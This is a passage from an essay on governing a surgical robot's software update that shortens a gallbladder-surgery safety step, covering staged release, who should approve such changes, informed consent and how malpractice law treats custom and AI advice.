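This is true, but it doesn't raise the threshold in the formula. The robot would spread a good technique as widely as a bad one, so *B* and *H* grow by the same factor and their ratio stays the same. Conventions can also spread errors widely, as happened with the radical mastectomy. Scale does make it more valuable to test a technique before adopting it, because a test on a few thousand patients protects far more people than it exposes.

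Scale is also a good reason to release a change in stages. If an injury takes a year to show, a full release of a shortcut that doubles the injury rate would cause about 120 extra injuries before the first results arrive, compared with about six for a release to 5% of hospitals. Staged release helps less with injuries that show immediately, because a CUSUM chart takes about 3,200 operations to detect a doubling, however quickly surgeons perform them.

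The graded standard works best, with the grades set by the formula. It allows the new angle on little evidence but requires a trial of the early cut because *H* is severe, permanent and poorly known, not because the technique is new. Someone still has to estimate *p* and *H*, and decide how many minutes to treat as equivalent to an injury.

### Who should approve the change?

Each of the candidates knows something useful, and each has a reason not to decide alone.

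| Who | What they can judge well | Why they should not decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | This patient's anatomy and wishes | Sees too few injuries to compare techniques |
| Hospital | Whether its staff and equipment are ready | Has few cases, and gains from shorter operations |
| Ethics board | Whether a study treats its participants fairly | Usually has no role once the study ends |
| Professional society | What competent surgeons would accept | Members learned the convention, and some work for makers |
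| Regulator | Whether the maker's evidence supports the release | Depends largely on data from the maker |
| Maker | What changed in the software | Profits from the release |

*Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, a paper by Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues on the website of the American surgeons' society SAGES, would give hospitals a large role in these decisions. It recommends that every institution have a governance committee of clinicians, AI experts and patients to review and regularly audit AI systems. It also recommends a chief health AI officer, and staff who check how doctors use AI at the bedside, much as hospital pharmacists check how doctors use drugs. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that many hospitals can't afford this, and suggest sharing the work with specialty societies and insurers. Hashimoto discloses that he is a consultant for Medtronic,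 a large device company. Such ties are common among the surgeons who know these systems best, which is a reason to include people without them in the decisions.

A hospital committee can decide whether its own teams are ready for the early cut, but it sees too few injuries to judge whether the cut is safe. The regulator should therefore decide whether to release a deviation like this one, using evidence from many hospitals. A panel that includes patients should fix the margin before the trial begins, because the margin sets how many extra injuries are acceptable in exchange for shorter operations. Each hospital could then choose whether to switch the early cut on, and each surgeon could refuse it for a particular patient. The maker should propose the change and supply the data, but on its own it should approve only changes like the new angle.

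None of these people should count the system's own confidence as further evidence. If the robot labels a tube as the cystic duct and reports 99% confidence, it has calculated both the label and the percentage from the same images, with a network trained on the same recordings. If scarring makes the main bile duct look like the cystic duct, the label will be wrong and the confidence may still be high. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that AI systems can make mistakes with high confidence, and less predictably than people do. A second copy of the network would make the same mistakes, so its agreement isn't further evidence either.

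Researchers can make the confidence percentage informative by checking how often the labels are correct. If 990 of 1,000 tubes labelled as cystic ducts with 99% confidence turn out to be cystic ducts, surgeons have grounds to trust the percentage in similar patients. But the evidence is that count, which came from outside the system. Even a perfectly accurate percentage would measure only how likely the label is to be correct, not whether cutting early leads to fewer injuries.

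### What the patient must be told

Before an operation, a surgeon must explain what it involves, its benefits and risks, and the reasonable alternatives. Hashimoto and colleagues would have the surgeon also explain the AI's role, the safeguards, the surgeon's training with the system, and how care would differ without it.

Chappell and Teven (2023), in *How Should Surgeons Consider Emerging Innovations in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics?*, discuss a hypothetical patient whose surgeon recommends a largely untested AI-assisted operation. They want the surgeon to tell the patient what is still unknown, including exactly how the software reaches its decisions. They suspect that true informed consent may be impossible until extensive experience has shown the procedure to be safe, and suggest that a review board might have to approve each case or series. Their doubt about consent seems too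 strong, because people can understand that a risk is unknown and still choose to join a trial. But consent does not replace missing evidence, so a surgeon should not offer an untested deviation as ordinary care just because patients agree to it.

The surgeon should tell the patient about the early cut but does not need to mention the new angle. The patient should hear that the robot leaves out part of a safety step that surgeons are taught to complete, and that this saves about ten minutes. The surgeon should add that the trial could not rule out two extra bile duct injuries per 1,000 operations, and that the robot can do the full dissection instead.

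British courts once left such disclosures largely to doctors. In *Sidaway* (1985), a surgeon had not mentioned a less than 1% risk of paralysis, and the House of Lords rejected the patient's claim. In *Montgomery* (2015), a doctor had not warned a small, diabetic woman about a danger of vaginal birth, and the Supreme Court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider it significant. An injury rate of 0.3% is low, but many patients would want to know that a robot's time-saving technique might be raising it.

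Hall's *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery* reports that American courts place the duty to obtain consent on the treating physician, not the hospital. This is awkward for software because the maker knows far more than the surgeon about what the latest version does, so the surgeon will need the maker to describe plainly every deviation from established technique. If an update introduces the early cut after a patient has signed the consent form but before her operation, the surgeon should either ask for her consent again or have the robot use the older version.

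### How malpractice law treats custom

In most negligence cases, following common practice is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't prove it. The classic American example is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm, and neither had a working radio to pick up the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held these owners liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

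Doctors received more legal deference. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) describes the conventional view in 20th-century America, under which physicians' customary practice set the legal standard. Its defenders argued that jurors can't judge medical methods and that doctors will put patients before profit. One court concluded that customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective", and Wisconsin's Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 2017. Under such a rule, a surgeon who obtained the critical view would be legally safe, even though the outcome evidence for it is thin. The argument that doctors put patients before profit becomes weaker if a company's software shapes what surgeons customarily do.

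Under the respectable-minority doctrine, also called "two schools of thought", American courts generally protect a doctor who uses a method that a respectable minority of the profession accepts. The first surgeons to use the early cut would have no such minority. If hundreds of hospitals later ran the same version of the software, a court would have to decide whether their surgeons had each judged the technique acceptable or had merely installed an update.

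English law has a similar rule. In *Bolam* (1957), a hospital gave a patient electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant or restraints, and he was badly injured. Doctors disagreed about whether these precautions were necessary, and the jury found for the hospital. Under the resulting test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports the practice. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that this opinion must have a logical basis, and that a judge may reject it in the rare case that it does not. Surgeons who defended the early cut only by citing shorter operating times might fail that test, because they would have ignored the risk the convention exists to prevent.

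American law has been moving away from custom. Peters found in 2000 that roughly 40% of states used the language of reasonable care rather than customary care. In 2024 the American Law Institute approved its first restatement of malpractice law. The institute is a body of judges, lawyers and professors whose summaries of the law often influence courts. The new standard, quoted in Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025), is the care that a doctor's peers would consider competent in a comparable situation. Customary practice is still relevant, but juries can decide that it falls short. The restatement is not binding, and *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) warns that many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

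Under the restatement, following an authoritative guideline can support a doctor's defence, but breaking one can't by itself prove negligence. A surgeon who obtained the critical view could therefore cite a guideline that recommends it, but a patient injured after an early cut would also need an expert to testify that the care was not competent.

### When a surgeon follows the machine

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019), the best-known analysis of AI advice and malpractice, sets out eight scenarios. They vary by whether the AI recommends standard care, whether its advice is right, and whether the doctor follows it. The doctor is likely to be liable in only two, where the patient receives non-standard care and is injured, whether or not the AI recommended that care. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*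 quotes the paper's conclusion that the legally "safest" use of medical AI is as "a confirmatory tool". A surgeon who worries about lawsuits would therefore ignore the AI whenever it proposed something better than the convention, which is when it could be most useful.

Price and colleagues expected this to change in stages. They thought courts would probably accept reliance on AI as a defence well before holding doctors liable for rejecting its advice, according to HealthExec. The convention may already matter less to jurors than it does in law. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a public survey suggesting that doctors who reject an AI's advice to depart from standard care are no safer from blame if the patient does badly.

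An AI that only advises is a simpler case than a robot that cuts. When a surgeon confirms the view and the robot places the clip, an injury might be traced to the maker, the hospital or the surgeon. Hashimoto and colleagues explain that the maker can be liable for a defective design, poor testing or a missing warning. The hospital can be liable for failing to vet, update or withdraw the system. The surgeon can be liable for following advice that a prudent surgeon would have recognised as wrong. Contracts between the maker and the hospital may shift the cost before any case reaches court. Medical Economics (2025) reports that most of the 18 American and European surgeons in focus groups accepted that final responsibility was theirs.

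That acceptance is convenient for makers but may be unfair to surgeons. Hall describes an old doctrine that made the surgeon, as "captain of the ship", liable for everyone's negligence in the operating room. Many modern courts instead ask whether the surgeon controlled how a colleague did the work. By that reasoning, a surgeon with half a second to stop a bad movement hardly controls it. But those cases concerned nurses and other doctors, and no court seems to have applied their reasoning to a learned policy.

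Whom an injured patient can sue depends partly on the device's route to market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal premarket approval blocks most state-law claims that a device's design was unsafe. A 1996 decision had left such claims open for devices cleared through the 510(k) route. If the gallbladder robot had premarket approval, a patient might be unable to sue the maker over the early cut itself, leaving only the surgeon and the hospital to sue. A claim against the maker might survive if it had broken federal rules, for instance by releasing the early cut without a required submission.

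### When the old technique becomes the fault

Suppose several large trials show that the early cut halves bile duct injuries, from 0.3% to 0.15% of operations. Across 40,000 operations a year, continuing with full dissection would cause about 60 avoidable injuries, and at some point it becomes wrong to keep to the convention.

A legal standard based on custom lags behind the evidence. Peters reports that university physicians have often told him it was safer to "stay in the pack" with discredited practices than to abandon them. He also cites an account of cancer specialists who were so sure of the radical mastectomy that they prevented trials of it for decades. Even undisputed advances can spread slowly. Fifteen years after a major study showed that strict control of blood sugar reduces the complications of diabetes, only one patient in four was getting the recommended number of tests each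 year. The respectable-minority doctrine can prolong the delay, because it also protects a minority that is behind the times.

At the other extreme, a court could hold a surgeon liable for keeping to the established technique. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a 32-year-old woman lost her sight to glaucoma. Eye doctors did not routinely test people under 40, because only about one in 25,000 had the disease. Washington State's Supreme Court found her doctor negligent even though he had followed that custom. Critics have attacked the decision ever since, and the new restatement calls it anomalous. The case against a surgeon who kept to the old technique would be stronger, because the trials would have shown directly that it causes more injuries.

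Fault should still depend on what the surgeon had available. A hospital that owned the robot and kept the early cut switched off without a good reason would resemble the tug owners who went without radios. A hospital without the robot would not, and the restatement counts local resources among the relevant circumstances. Its surgeons shouldn't start cutting early by hand, because the trials would have tested a robot that might see ducts through fat better than a person can. They would be little evidence that the shortcut is safe for human surgeons.

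Professional societies could shorten the transition by revising their guidelines promptly and setting a target date for hospitals to train their teams. Otherwise, a surgeon could keep citing the old guideline as a defence.

Some patients will refuse the new technique even when it is proven. Chappell and Teven argue that the surgeon should tell them it is likely to give a better result, then respect their choice. They suggest that a surgeon who is no longer comfortable doing the older operation refer the patient to someone with more experience of it. Hospitals can make these referrals only if enough surgeons still complete the full dissection by hand.
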